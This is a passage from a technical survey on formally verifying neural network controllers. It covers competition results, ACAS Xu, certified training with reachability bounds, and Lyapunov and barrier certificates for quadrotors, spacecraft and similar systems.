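The search for a fixed point may never end, and no algorithm can avoid this in every case, because exact reachability is undecidable for general *hybrid systems*, which combine continuous motion with discrete switching. Such a system can imitate a computer by storing a program's memory in its continuous variables and using the switches to carry out instructions. An algorithm that could always determine whether the system reaches a given state could therefore determine whether any program halts, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can do this.

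For a ReLU network and piecewise linear dynamics over a fixed number of steps, there are only finitely many combinations of active ReLUs and linear pieces of the dynamics, so an exact solver could in principle always determine what the controller can reach. In practice, it may run out of time or memory first.

An "unknown" verdict can therefore mean that the bounds were too loose, that the verifier ran out of time, or that the controller has a real flaw that the search for counterexamples missed. In one task from the ARCH-COMP competition for closed-loop verifiers, for example, a spacecraft has to approach another for 40 seconds without exceeding a speed limit that decreases as the distance shrinks. Its controller, trained by reinforcement learning, looks safe in simulation, but none of the four tools in the 2026 competition proved it safe.

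CORA's computed set grew uncontrollably. The tool JuliaReach was not precise enough for the full task, but it proved the controller safe when the range of initial velocities was halved. Sasaki and colleagues attribute the difficulty to the nonlinear speed limit. The margin is also very small, because the spacecraft is already travelling at 98% of the limit in the worst corner of the full starting region. Halving the velocity range lowers this to 49%. Kresse and colleagues' proof for unlimited time, described earlier, was for a version of the same task.

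### ACAS Xu: one decision or a whole encounter

The standard test case for neural network verifiers is ACAS Xu, a set of 45 networks that advise an aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision. Each has 300 ReLU units in six layers. Its five inputs describe the positions and motion of two aircraft, and its five outputs score the possible advisories. The network recommends the one with the lowest score.

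In 2017, Guy Katz and colleagues used these networks to test Reluplex, an exact solver based on satisfiability methods. They checked ten properties, each about a single decision. For example, the network must not report "clear of conflict" when another aircraft is straight ahead and approaching. According to Ladner and colleagues, the original checks took between seconds and days, and some never finished. In the 2026 competition, three tools settled all 186 combinations of network and property within a limit of 116 seconds per combination. They proved 139 and found counterexamples for the other 47.

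Even if all 186 checks had succeeded, they would not have proved that the aircraft stay apart. After each advisory, the pilot responds, both aircraft move, and the networks choose another advisory from the new positions. A proof of safety has to cover this whole sequence. Closed-loop proofs for neural controllers came later, and the ARCH-COMP category for them dates from 2019.

That category includes VerticalCAS, a related system that advises pilots to climb or descend. It has nine networks, and the previous advisory determines which one produces the next. In the test, an aircraft is about 130 ft above another and descending towards it. The two must stay more than 100 ft apart vertically for ten one-second steps. An advisory usually permits several accelerations, so the table shows the verdicts for two assumptions about how the pilot responds.

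| Initial descent | Pilot takes the middle acceleration | Pilot takes the one that leads closest to the other aircraft |
|---|---|---|
| 19.5 ft/s | safe | safe |
| 22.5 ft/s | safe | unsafe |
| 25.5 ft/s | unsafe | unsafe |
| 28.5 ft/s | unsafe | unsafe |

CORA and CROWN-Reach agreed on all eight cases, and each took less than half a second per case. Some of the starting states are unrecoverable, so the networks did not cause every failure. At 28.5 ft/s, even the strongest climb that the rules permit would leave the aircraft less than 98 ft apart after two seconds. At 22.5 ft/s, however, a prompt climb would have kept them more than 100 ft apart.

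The "safe" verdicts are also limited because the proofs assume the pilot follows a fixed rule, while the original task allows any permitted acceleration at every step. Even the second column does not cover every pilot, because the acceleration that looks worst at one step may not be part of the worst sequence.

### What the tools could handle in 2026

VNN-COMP tests how well verifiers handle single evaluations of a network. In 2026 its main track had 3,373 problems, and α,β-CROWN came first, solving 3,164 (94%). The largest network was an image classifier with 138 million parameters, for which α,β-CROWN proved all 18 properties. Many of the other problems also concern images, but some involve control. Three tools solved all 12 problems in a set of learned safety certificates for systems with two to six state variables. The same tools can check Lyapunov and barrier conditions, because these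 also require checking the sign of a function over a region.

Closed-loop verifiers work at a much smaller scale. None of the controllers in ARCH-COMP 2026 had more than 1,000 neurons, five hidden layers or 12 inputs. The table shows how long three of the tools took to complete the proofs for some of the tasks. A dash means the competition report gives no result.

| Task | State variables | Control steps | CORA | CROWN-Reach | JuliaReach |
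|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car following | 6 | 50 | 3 s | 3 s | 0.5 s |
| Turning a rigid body | 6 | 30 | 5 s | 3 s | 7 s |
| Double pendulum | 4 | 20 | unknown | 67 s | 825 s |
| Quadrotor | 12 | 50 | 33 s | 3,466 s | unknown |
| Spacecraft docking | 4 | 40 | unknown | – | unknown |

The number of state variables in a task does not predict well how hard the task is to prove. CORA proved the quadrotor task in about half a minute but failed on the double pendulum, which has a third as many variables. JuliaReach proved the double pendulum task but failed on the quadrotor, although it could prove the quadrotor task for a starting region 100 times narrower in each of six variables.

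Frequent control decisions also make proofs harder. The competition's cart-pole task requires 500 decisions in ten seconds, and Sasaki and colleagues suggest that errors build up over so many steps. CORA completed the proof only for a starting region 40% as wide as the original in each of four variables, which is less than 3% of the original volume.

Whether a controller meets its specification can depend on how often it updates its action. CORA, CROWN-Reach and JuliaReach proved that a controller for a single pendulum meets its specification when it updates every 0.05 s. A fourth tool, immrax, treats the network as reacting continuously, and under that assumption the same controller fails.

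Progress on closed loops has also been slow. The 2026 competition used the same 12 tasks as the 2025 one, and the returning tools proved almost exactly the same ones as the year before. The main improvement was in speed. JuliaReach's time for the double pendulum fell from 40 minutes to 14.

### Errors in the verifier

A proof is only as reliable as the software that produces it. In VNN-COMP 2026, eight of the 13 tools gave at least one answer that counted as incorrect, including α,β-CROWN with one and NeuralSAT with 94. These figures include both invalid counterexamples and false proofs, but only a false proof would lead an engineer to trust an unsafe controller. Vibecheck, which two researchers built in two months with an AI coding agent, came second overall and had no incorrect answers.

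The competition can detect a false proof only if another tool finds a valid counterexample. One entrant, SobolBox, received credit for 204 "safe" verdicts even though its method relies on sampling and, as its developer acknowledges, isn't sound. Rounding may also make a verdict very close to the boundary wrong for the real controller, because many verifiers model the network with exact real numbers while the hardware it runs on rounds every result. Some verifiers can already produce a proof that separate software can check, and Ladner and colleagues want the competition to require one eventually for every "safe" verdict.

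## Training the controller so that the proof succeeds

A controller that behaves well in every test can still be very hard to verify. The reward used in training depends only on the actions the network outputs, but a verifier's bounds also depend on how the weights produce those actions.

Suppose the lane-keeping network from the previous section has two extra units that both compute $\mathrm{ReLU}(x)$. The network adds $c$ times one of them and subtracts $c$ times the other:

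$$u(x) = -0.5\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x) + 0.5\,\mathrm{ReLU}(-x) + c\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x) - c\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x)$$

The extra terms cancel, so the vehicle drives exactly as before and halves its distance from the middle of the lane at every step. But a linear relaxation bounds each unit separately. To get an upper bound, it uses the upper line for the added unit and the lower line for the subtracted one. With a slope of 0.5, these lines are 0.5 apart, so the computed range grows from ±0.75 to ±(0.75 + 0.5$c$). With $c = 4$, the range is ±2.75, which is far outside the lane, and the proof fails. Even the best slopes only reduce the range to ±2.25.

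Splitting the lane at zero would still make this proof succeed. But a larger network can have hundreds of units that partly cancel, each switching on at a different place, and the verifier may run out of time before making enough splits. The reward is the same for every value of $c$, so training for reward alone does not favor a smaller $c$. *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2026) notes that proofs have become harder to obtain as learned controllers have grown.

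### Putting the bounds into the loss

Bound propagation computes its bounds from the network's weights by simple arithmetic, so the training software can calculate how each weight affects the bounds. In the example, the upper bound rises by 0.5 for every unit increase in $c$. If the loss includes this bound, training reduces $c$, and once $c$ is below 0.5 the proof succeeds without splitting.

Chaudhury, Estornell and Everett (2025), in *Learning Verifiable Control Policies Using Relaxed Verification*, tested this on a simulated vehicle that sets its speed and turning rate. At every training step, their software computes a box around the states the vehicle could reach after each of $T$ control steps. One term of the loss is the total volume of these boxes:

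$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{vol}} = \sum_{t=0}^{T} \prod_i \left(\overline{x}_{t,i} - \underline{x}_{t,i}\right)$$

Here $\overline{x}_{t,i}$ and $\underline{x}_{t,i}$ are the upper and lower bounds on state variable $i$ after $t$ steps. One controller was trained with a weight of 4 on this term and another with a weight of 0.05. The two controllers drove almost identically, and their sampled trajectories covered nearly the same states, but the computed bounds were much tighter for the first. A verifier would need a slower method, such as branch and bound, to get similarly tight bounds for the second.

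Bounds cover every state in a region at once, while counterexample-guided training, described in the next section, works with individual failing states. Chaudhury and colleagues point out that it is not obvious which states to sample or how many.

### The loss in verified safe reinforcement learning

Chaudhury and colleagues used no reward from the environment. In *Verified Safe Reinforcement Learning for Neural Network Dynamic Models*, Wu, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2024) combined bounds with ordinary reinforcement learning. They aimed for a controller that earns a high reward and provably stays safe for its first $K$ steps from every state in a given starting region.

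A small ReLU network represents the system's dynamics. One control step is then the controller network followed by the dynamics network, and $k$ steps are $k$ copies of this pair in a row. These copies form a single deep network, whose outputs α,β-CROWN can bound as it would for any other network.

The loss has two parts:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{RL}} + \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{bound}}$$

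$\mathcal{L}_{\text{RL}}$ is the loss of an ordinary safe learning algorithm, which covers reward and the violations that occur in sampled runs. $\mathcal{L}_{\text{bound}}$ measures how far the computed boxes extend into unsafe states, and it is zero when none of them do. If an obstacle occupies the interval from $a$ to $b$ and the computed position lies between $x_{\text{lo}}$ and $x_{\text{hi}}$, the cost of that box is

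$$C = \max(0,\; x_{\text{hi}} - a)\cdot\max(0,\; b - x_{\text{lo}})$$

Suppose an obstacle blocks a road from 50 m to 52 m, and the bounds place the car between 45 m and 51 m after $k$ steps. The cost is $1 \cdot 7 = 7$. Lowering the upper bound by 10 cm reduces the cost by 0.7, but raising the lower bound by 10 cm reduces it by only 0.1. Training therefore mainly holds the car back instead of pushing it past the obstacle. Once the upper bound is at 50 m, the cost is zero and this part of the loss has no further effect.

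The weight $\lambda$ changes during training:

$$\lambda = \min\left(\lambda_{\max},\; a_r\,\frac{\mathcal{L}_{\text{RL}}}{\mathcal{L}_{\text{bound}}}\right)$$

This adjustment keeps the bound term at a fixed fraction $a_r$ of the ordinary loss until $\lambda$ reaches its cap. Without it, the term would lose influence as the boxes got close to clearing the obstacle, when only a little more improvement would make the proof succeed.

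### Lengthening the horizon one step at a time

Bounds over 50 steps are usually far too loose at the start of training to be of any use. Wu and colleagues therefore use a *curriculum*, which begins with an easy version of the task and makes it gradually harder:

1. An ordinary safe learning algorithm trains an initial controller, and the software divides the starting region into a grid of cells. It gives priority to splitting the variables that appear in the safety rules, such as position and angle.
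2. For the current step $k$, the verifier computes a box for each cell and lists the cells whose boxes overlap the unsafe states.
3. Training on the combined loss continues until the list is empty or a maximum number of rounds has passed.
4. The software stores every cell whose box comes close to the unsafe states, along with the step number. It then moves on to step $k+1$.

Later training keeps using the stored cells, because otherwise a change that makes step 30 safe could push the box for step 12 into an obstacle. Kresse and colleagues raise the same concern about retraining in general, which changes a controller everywhere and can introduce new failures. In the full loss, $\mathcal{L}_{\text{bound}}$ adds the cost of the unproved cells at step $k$ to the cost of each stored cell at its own step.

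Longer horizons also use more memory, because the software has to keep all $k$ copies of the closed loop to calculate gradients. Wu and colleagues solve this with *incremental verification*. To bound the state at step 40, for instance, the verifier could first compute the box after 10 steps, use it as the starting region for the next 10, and so on. The software then needs gradients only for the last 10 steps. Because the same controller acts at every step, tightening the bounds on the last stretch tends to tighten the earlier ones too.

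Using stretches of several steps loses less precision than starting from a new box at every step. It also avoids a problem with training one step at a time, where the controller learns to be safe at step $k$ by ending that step just short of an obstacle while still moving towards it. It is then too late to make step $k+1$ safe.

In a test on a quadrotor that moves in a vertical plane, 20 rounds of training with a 20-step horizon took 20 seconds with incremental verification and 152 seconds without it. For a quadrotor that moves in three dimensions, training with a horizon of only eight steps took 50 seconds with incremental verification and 404 seconds without it.

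### Separate controllers for different starting states

The curriculum doesn't guarantee a proof, because it moves on after the maximum number of rounds even if some cells remain unproved. Wu and colleagues therefore verify the finished controller over the whole horizon and keep it for the cells where the proof succeeds. They group the remaining cells by the kind of violation, for example by which obstacle the boxes overlap, and train a copy of the controller further on each group. They repeat this until every cell has a controller with a proof. In operation, the system uses the controller for the cell that contains its starting state throughout the run.

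Using several controllers makes training easier because no single network has to handle every starting state. On the three-dimensional quadrotor, the proof covered 74.7% of the starting region with one controller and 100% with more. On the two-dimensional quadrotor with fixed obstacles, coverage rose from 97.6% to 100% with four controllers. However, the procedure is not guaranteed to finish, and it cannot succeed if the starting region contains a state from which a safety violation within the horizon is unavoidable.

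### Results on five tasks

Wu and colleagues compared their method with six others. Earlier sections described PPO-Lagrangian, PPO with a PID multiplier and RESPO. CAP and MBPPO learn a model of the system and use it to train under a safety constraint, and the sixth method uses barrier functions. The table shows the longest horizon with a proof that covers the entire starting region. The baseline with the longest horizon is not always the one with the highest reward.

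| Task | State variables | Steps proved, best baseline | Steps proved, new method | Reward, best baseline | Reward, new method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lane following | 3 | 8 | 80 | 383 | 214 |
| Car among moving obstacles | 4 | 13 | 50 | 393 | 401 |
| Flat quadrotor, fixed obstacles | 6 | 14 | 50 | 411 | 401 |
| Flat quadrotor, moving obstacles | 6 | 8 | 50 | 374 | 364 |
| 3D quadrotor, fixed obstacles | 12 | 4 | 15 | 145 | 122 |

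On three tasks, requiring the proof reduced the reward little or not at all. The difference between 401 and 411 on the flat quadrotor is well within the variation between runs, which had a standard deviation of at least 20 for both methods.

In lane following, the new method earned 44% less reward than RESPO. Its proof covered 80 steps against RESPO's 8, but the advantage looks smaller once partial proofs are counted, because RESPO's controller had an 80-step proof for 99.8% of the starting region. The baseline horizons are short because a proof that must cover every start can fail on a few difficult cells. An engineer could keep RESPO's controller where its 80-step proof succeeds and use the more cautious one for the remaining 0.2%, following Wu and colleagues' idea of choosing a controller by the starting state.

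The method quickly runs into difficulty as the number of variables grows, as the three-dimensional quadrotor shows. Each control step lasts 0.02 seconds for both quadrotors, so 50 steps are one second of flight and 15 steps are 0.3 seconds.

### Tested safety and proved safety

Wu and colleagues also tested each controller on ten million sampled starting states. The table gives the percentages for the flat quadrotor with fixed obstacles.

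| Method | Proved safe, 50 steps | Safe in tests, 50 steps | Safe in tests, 500 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO-Lagrangian | 0% | 83.4% | 83.4% |
| PPO with PID multiplier | 0% | 99.3% | 97.5% |
| CAP | 0% | 99.5% | 99.5% |
| MBPPO | 58.9% | 99.9% | 84.5% |
| Barrier functions | 0% | 89.9% | 89.7% |
| RESPO | 60.4% | 99.9% | 99.9% |
| New method | 100% | 100% | 100% |

PPO with a PID multiplier was safe from 99.3% of the sampled starts over 50 steps, but the verifier could not prove safety for any part of the starting region. The verifier stops splitting a cell once it reaches a minimum size, and the cell fails if its bounds are still too loose or if it contains even one unsafe start. Because the other 0.7% of sampled starts did fail in testing, a proof for the whole region was impossible.

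MBPPO was safe from 99.9% of starting states for the first second but from only 84.5% over ten seconds. A 50-step proof does not rule out a similar drop in safety after its last step.

The new method is therefore proven safe only for the first 50 steps, but tests give strong evidence that it stays safe for 500. They found no failures in ten million samples, so the share of starts that lead to a failure within 500 steps is below about three in ten million, at 95% confidence. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that their finite-horizon guarantee is clearly weaker than an invariant set, but argue that it is more practical to obtain.

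The proofs also concern a network that approximates the dynamics, which for the flat quadrotor has two layers of six ReLU units each. A proof about the real equations of motion would need a bound on the approximation error at every step. The safety condition applies only to the state at each control step, so the proofs don't cover the motion in between. Some obstacles are only 0.1 units wide, and a quadrotor could cut across a corner of one between two steps.

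### Set-based reinforcement learning

A controller may also have to work with inaccurate sensors. In *Training Verifiably Robust Agents Using Set-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wendl, Koller and colleagues (2024) train a network on sets of possible sensor readings. If each reading can be off by up to $\epsilon$, the possible readings form a small box around the true state $x$. The software passes this box through the network to compute a set containing every action the network might choose.

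It represents these sets as *zonotopes*, which have the form

$$\{\,c + G\beta \;:\; -1 \le \beta_i \le 1\,\}$$

The vector $c$ is the centre of the zonotope, and each column of the matrix $G$ is a direction in which the set extends. If every direction is parallel to an axis, the zonotope is an upright box. Slanted directions let it represent how two quantities rise and fall together, which separate intervals cannot do.

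During training, the simulator executes the action at the centre of the set. In the simpler of two versions, the network is trained to increase

$$Q(x, c) - \frac{\eta}{\epsilon}\sum_i \ln w_i$$

where $Q$ is the learned estimate of future reward, $w_i$ is the width of the set along action variable $i$, and $\eta$ sets the strength of the penalty. Because of the logarithm, halving the range of an action earns the same bonus whether the range shrinks from 2 to 1 or from 0.2 to 0.1.

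The penalty favours controllers that react gently to sensor readings. With a sensor error of ±0.1, a controller that steers by $-0.5x$ has an action range of width 0.1, while one that steers by $-5x$ has a range of width 1. Narrower ranges also produce less spread in the next state, so the bounds stay tighter over many steps. But a controller that ignored its sensors would have the narrowest range, so too strong a penalty makes the controller unresponsive.

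Unlike Wu and colleagues' method, this training bounds only one decision at a time, not the system's motion, so it can use any simulator. The closed-loop proof comes afterwards and still requires a model of the system.

Wendl and colleagues tested the method on navigation, an inverted pendulum and two quadrotor tasks, using networks with hidden layers of 64 and 32 units. They computed a guaranteed lower limit on the total reward under any allowed sensor error. They could verify their controllers for errors up to nine times larger than they could for controllers from the other methods. On the quadrotor that only moves up and down, the guarantee held for errors larger than those used in training.

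The other methods included three kinds of *adversarial training*, in which the network is trained on individual sensor errors chosen to mislead it. Networks trained this way resisted the attacks used in training, but their guaranteed rewards were no better than those of ordinarily trained networks, because a proof has to cover every possible error.

Set-based training also made proofs faster. The table shows the time four tools needed to verify one controller of each kind on the navigation task. A dash means the tool could not complete the proof.

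| Training | CORA | CROWN-Reach | JuliaReach | NNV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 423 s | 130 s | – | – |
| Set-based | 2 s | 21 s | 4 s | 1,903 s |

Of the verifiers, only CORA uses the same software and kind of set as the training, so the improvement is not specific to one of them. The simpler version took a little under twice as long to train as the ordinary method. A second version, which also passes sets through the reward estimate, took about five times as long.

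The more robust controllers can perform worse when the sensors are accurate. The up-and-down quadrotor, for example, flew to its target more slowly. Wendl and colleagues also tested a one-legged hopping robot, whose dynamics are too complex for current closed-loop verifiers. Its controller resisted simulated attacks better than ordinary controllers did, but its robustness has not been proved.

### Longer horizons and larger systems

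Newer methods extend this approach to unlimited time, unknown dynamics and more state variables, though none of them does all three.

To extend the proof beyond a fixed horizon, Chaudhury and colleagues add a loss term that penalises changes in the computed box from one step to the next. On the simulated vehicle, the box after step 23 lay entirely inside the box after step 22, so by induction the vehicle can never leave the step-22 box once it is there. This invariant set was about 5.5 units long and 1 unit wide, and it contained the goal. Without the extra term, sampled trajectories often suggested that an invariant set existed, but the bounds were too loose to prove it. The researchers also trained a controller for a quadrotor, using a model with six state variables that leaves out rotation. The computed boxes avoided two obstacles for 20 steps of 0.4 s, or eight seconds of flight.

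*Conformal Reachability for Safe Control in Unknown Environments* (Ma, Kantaros and colleagues, including Wu and Vorobeychik, 2026) drops the assumption that the dynamics are known. Its algorithm, ReCORS, learns a model of the system, measures the model's errors on separate test runs and widens the computed sets to allow for them. A curriculum again lengthens the horizon during training. On a cart-pole task, ReCORS had a useful guarantee for 50 steps or more, while none of the five baselines had one beyond 20 steps. On some quadrotor tasks, two baselines matched its horizon, but only because their controllers had learned to keep the drones almost still.

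The guarantee is probabilistic. If the check succeeds for $n$ of $N$ sampled starting states, the formula for the probability of a safe run gives at least

$$\left(\frac{n}{N} - \sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2N}}\right)(1-\alpha)(1-\delta)$$

where $\alpha$ is the allowed rate of model errors larger than the margin and $\delta$ accounts for the limited sample. Ma and colleagues used $N = 2{,}000$, $\alpha = 0.1$ and $\delta = 0.05$. Even if every check succeeds, the result is then only 83%, which is far from enough for a rule that must never be broken.

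*Probabilistic Reachable-Action Verification of Visuomotor Policies via Set-Based Training* (2026) applies the idea to robots that act on camera images. Sets become too loose as they pass through a large network, so this method introduces them at a layer with few variables, followed by a small network. The policy learns to imitate example actions while an adjustable multiplier keeps the average width of the action sets below a target.

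For systems with more state variables, *Parallel Differentiable Reachability for Learning and Planning with Certified Neural Dynamics* (Shen and Chou, 2026) presents a tool that computes many reachable sets at once on a graphics processor. The controllers learn to imitate an existing controller, with a penalty on the size of the sets. In pushing and quadrotor tasks, the penalty made the sets much tighter with only a slight loss of accuracy.

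The tool also bounded the motion of six connected quadrotors, with 72 state variables between them, over 100 steps of 0.02 s. The computation took 0.2 seconds, and the position ranges were on average 1.37 times as wide as those of 100,000 sampled runs. This tested only the bounds, not a controller trained by reinforcement learning. But when Shen and Chou extended the horizon fivefold for a single quadrotor's controller, 42% of the computed sets became infinitely large, and splitting the starting region lowered this only to 24%.

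## Learning a safety certificate together with the controller

Proofs that follow a controller step by step get harder as the horizon grows, because each step adds error to the computed sets of reachable states. A *certificate*, a function that assigns a number to each state, avoids this problem because the proof only has to show how that number changes in one step. The verifier still has to check this for every state in a region, but the result then holds for all time. A certificate also makes the controller easier to interpret, since a monitor can compute the number for the current state and compare it with a fixed threshold.

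### Lyapunov functions

A *Lyapunov function* $V$ behaves like energy that the system gradually loses. It is zero at the *equilibrium*, the state where the system should come to rest (such as a steady hover), and positive everywhere else, and it decreases along every trajectory. The states with $V(x) < \rho$ form a *level set*. Since $V$ never rises, a system that starts in a level set should stay there, and if the level set contains no unsafe states, the system is safe forever.

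This argument needs one more condition in practice, because a verifier checks only a limited box $\mathcal{B}$ of states. Let $g(x)$ be the next state of the closed loop. For every $x$ in the box with $V(x) < \rho$, the verifier has to prove that

$$V(g(x)) \le (1-\kappa)\,V(x) \quad \text{and} \quad g(x) \in \mathcal{B}$$

for some constant $\kappa$ between 0 and 1. Li and colleagues give a short proof that this is enough. Let $S$ be the part of the box where $V(x) < \rho$. If $x$ is in $S$, then $V(g(x))$ is also below $\rho$, and $g(x)$ is in the box, so $g(x)$ is in $S$ too. By induction the system never leaves $S$. After $k$ steps $V$ is at most $(1-\kappa)^k$ times its starting value, so the system also approaches the equilibrium.

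A system with two state variables shows why the next state has to stay in the box. Each step rotates the state clockwise by 45° around the origin and moves it 10% closer to the origin. With $V = x_1^2 + x_2^2$, each step reduces $V$ by 19%. Suppose the box runs from −1 to 1 in both variables and $\rho = 2$. The state (0.9, 0.9) has $V = 1.62$, and one step takes it to about (1.15, 0). $V$ has fallen to 1.31, but the state is now outside the box, where the conditions have not been checked. With $\rho = 1$, the level set is a disc that fits inside the box, and the proof works.

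The *region of attraction* contains all the states from which the system converges to the equilibrium. In this example it is the whole plane, but the proof certifies only a disc of radius 1.

The same argument can allow for bounded disturbances. If a disturbance adds at most $\nu$ to $V$ at each step, then $V$ stays at or below $\rho$ as long as $\nu \le \kappa\rho$. With $\kappa = 0.19$ and $\rho = 1$, the system tolerates disturbances that add at most 0.19 to $V$ per step.

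### Barrier certificates

Safety does not require a system to settle anywhere. A *barrier certificate* $B$ only separates the states that the system can reach from the unsafe ones. Kranzlmüller, Koller and colleagues (2026), in *Set-Based Training of Neural Barrier Certificates for Safety Verification of Dynamical Systems*, use three conditions:

1. $B$ is positive in every unsafe state.
2. $B$ is zero or negative in every starting state.
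3. Wherever $B$ is exactly zero, it is falling.

To reach an unsafe state, $B$ would have to rise through zero, and the third condition rules that out.

For example, suppose a controller always brakes a car at 3 m/s², and the car starts at least 100 m from a wall at no more than 20 m/s. Let $B = v^2/5 - d$, where $v$ is the car's speed and $d$ is its distance from the wall. Beyond the wall $d$ is negative, so $B$ is positive. At the start $B$ is at most $80 - 100 = -20$. While the car is moving, $B$ changes at the rate $-1.2v + v = -0.2v$, so it falls. $B$ therefore stays negative, and the car never passes the wall.

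A barrier certificate must hold for the actions one particular controller takes, whereas the control barrier functions used as filters require only that some safe action exists in each state.

### Training on counterexamples

Nobody knows a general formula for $V$ or $B$, so researchers train a neural network to represent it, often at the same time as the controller. The usual method is a loop between a learner and a verifier:

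1. The learner trains the controller and the certificate on sampled states until the conditions hold at all of them.
2. The verifier searches the whole region for a state where a condition fails.
3. If it finds one, the software adds that state to the training data and returns to the first step.
4. If it proves that no such state exists, the certificate is valid and the loop ends.

Many versions use a fast gradient-based search for counterexamples during training and run a sound verifier only at the end. The loop can also handle disturbances. In *Learning Neural Network Controllers with Certified Robust Performance via Adversarial Training*, Junnarkar, Sonmez and Arcak (2026) trained on counterexamples to a condition that allows for uncertainty in the system. They certified regions up to 78 times larger than with a conventional method based on matrix inequalities.

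The loop may never end. Correcting the network at one state can break a condition at another, and a continuous region has infinitely many states. If the starting region contains a state from which danger is unavoidable, no valid certificate exists and the loop runs until someone stops it. Even if a valid certificate exists, the network may be too small to represent it.

The decrease condition is also hard to satisfy near the equilibrium, where $V$ and the required decrease both shrink towards zero, so even a tiny error in the network violates it. A common remedy is to exclude a small level set around the equilibrium from the check. The proof then shows that the system enters this set and stays there, but not that it comes to rest.

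Training can also satisfy the Lyapunov condition in a useless way, by making $V$ so large that almost no state is in the level set. The loss therefore needs a term that rewards a large certified region.

### Training on bounds instead

*Certified training* puts the verifier's bounds into the loss, as in the previous section, instead of relying on individual counterexamples. Li and colleagues report that a quadrotor model trained this way was 5 times faster to verify than one trained on counterexamples.

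Shi, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Certified Training with Branch-and-Bound for Lyapunov-stable Neural Control*, report a larger gain. Their training data consist of boxes that together cover the whole region. For each box, the software computes an upper bound on how badly any state in it violates the Lyapunov condition, and training reduces these bounds. After each pass through the data, the software splits each box that still fails along the variable that would reduce the loss most. A gradient search for counterexamples runs alongside.

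For a quadrotor that moves in a vertical plane, training began with 46,336 boxes and ended with 29 million, of which 95.6% were already verified. The verifier α,β-CROWN then verified the remaining boxes by splitting them further. The table compares the result with that of an earlier controller trained on counterexamples, giving each region's volume in the units of the state variables.

| System | State variables | Time and region, counterexamples | Time and region, certified training |
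|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum, large torque | 2 | 33 s, 239 | 1.8 s, 505 |
| Flat quadrotor | 6 | 1.1 h, 3.3 | 49 s, 54 |
| Flat quadrotor, estimated state | 8 | 8.9 h, 6.7 × 10⁻⁹ | 0.8 h, 1.1 × 10⁻⁶ |

In the last row, the controller has to estimate its state from limited sensor readings, and the estimation errors count as extra variables. Part of the speed-up comes from giving the verifier the boxes produced during training. Without them, the six-variable proof took 144 seconds, and the eight-variable proof had not finished after 12 hours. Training itself often took longer than the older method.

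The certified regions are still small. The six-variable region fills about 1% of the box that Shi and colleagues searched, and the eight-variable region about 0.1%. The verification work also grows steeply with the number of variables. The final check examined 12 boxes for the pendulum, 154 million for the six-variable quadrotor and 2.7 billion for the eight-variable version.

### Looking for a larger region

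Some of the lost region comes from how researchers choose the training data. If a training box is fixed in advance, the certified region cannot extend beyond it. Li, Zhong and colleagues (2025), in *Two-Stage Learning of Stabilizing Neural Controllers via Zubov Sampling*, let the box grow and use a theorem by Zubov to decide which states to sample. The theorem describes a function whose value is below 1 exactly in the region of attraction. One such function is

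$$W(x) = \tanh\left(a \int_0^\infty \lVert x(t) \rVert^p \, dt\right)$$

where $x(t)$ is the trajectory that starts at $x$, measured from the equilibrium, and $a$ and $p$ are positive constants. The integral adds up the system's distance from the equilibrium over the whole future. If that total is finite, $W$ is below 1, and if the system never settles, $W$ is 1.

In the first stage, a network learns to approximate $W$ while the controller trains. Simulating each trajectory to the end would be slow, so the software simulates a short stretch, sometimes only 0.01 seconds, and uses the network's estimate for the rest. It takes half of its samples from states where the estimate is clearly below 1 and half from states where it is close to 1, so the data covers both sides of the boundary. Few random samples would fall inside the region, which in its final form filled less than 1% of the training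 box on the cart-pole task. The software also simulates trajectories from inside the estimated region and enlarges the box to contain them. The second stage removes the remaining counterexamples with the usual loop.

The table shows the average volume of the resulting regions over five training runs, alongside the volume for the best earlier method. For the cart-pole, the earlier method succeeded in only one of five runs, so its figure comes from that run.

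| System | State variables | Best earlier region | Two-stage region | Strongest check passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum, large torque | 2 | 488 | 2,946 | proof |
| Cart-pole | 4 | 0.93 | 306 | proof |
| Flat quadrotor | 6 | 45 | 6.6 million | search found no counterexample |
| 3D quadrotor | 12 | – | 1.2 billion | sampled trajectories converged |

The evidence is weakest for the largest regions in the table. For the planar quadrotor, Li and colleagues proved only that the system cannot leave one smaller level set, and that proof took 58 hours. The cart-pole proof took 21 hours, while the two-variable proofs took about four seconds each. For the 12-variable quadrotor, more than a million sampled trajectories converged, but longer searches often still found states that violated the Lyapunov condition.

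The comparison also favours the new method because Shi and colleagues' box for the cart-pole has a volume of only 16. Their method could not have certified a region of volume 306, however well training went.

Li and colleagues also tested the stages separately on the cart-pole. The counterexample loop alone never produced a controller that passed any of the checks, because without a good starting point the counterexamples piled up faster than training could remove them. With only the first stage, all sampled trajectories converged, but a search still found violations in every run. These violations meant that $V$ was not yet a proof, though the controller could still be good.

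### A loss of zero as the proof

Kranzlmüller and colleagues removed the separate verification step for barrier certificates. Their loss has one term for each of the three conditions, and each term uses guaranteed bounds over whole sets of states, which they represent as zonotopes. If the loss reaches zero, all three conditions hold everywhere and the certificate is valid.

The third condition is the hardest to bound because it applies to the states where $B = 0$, and this set changes whenever training changes the network. At each training step, the software splits the state space into pieces and discards those where it can prove $B$ isn't zero. It then bounds how fast $B$ changes on the remaining pieces.

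The researchers tested the method on 13 systems with two to nine state variables, with ten random starting networks for each, and all 130 runs succeeded. FOSSIL, a tool that uses the counterexample loop, succeeded in seven of ten runs on a six-variable system and eight of ten on an eight-variable one. On the eight-variable system it took 48 seconds on average, compared with one second for the new method. But FOSSIL was faster on four of the 13 systems, and on one of them it took 0.1 seconds and the new method took 19.

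The perfect success rate depends on choosing suitable settings for each system. On a linear system with four variables, the simplest network always worked, while larger ones succeeded in only 30% to 90% of runs. On a system with exponential terms, the simplest network never worked. The study certified systems with given equations of motion and did not train a controller, so it does not show that the method can train one together with a certificate.

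### A spacecraft that provably docks

In *Formally Verifying Deep Reinforcement Learning Controllers with Lyapunov Barrier Certificates*, Mandal, Amir and colleagues (2024) started from a controller trained by reinforcement learning on the spacecraft docking problem described earlier. The speed limit in that problem falls from about 0.22 m/s at a distance of 10 m to 0.2 m/s at the target.

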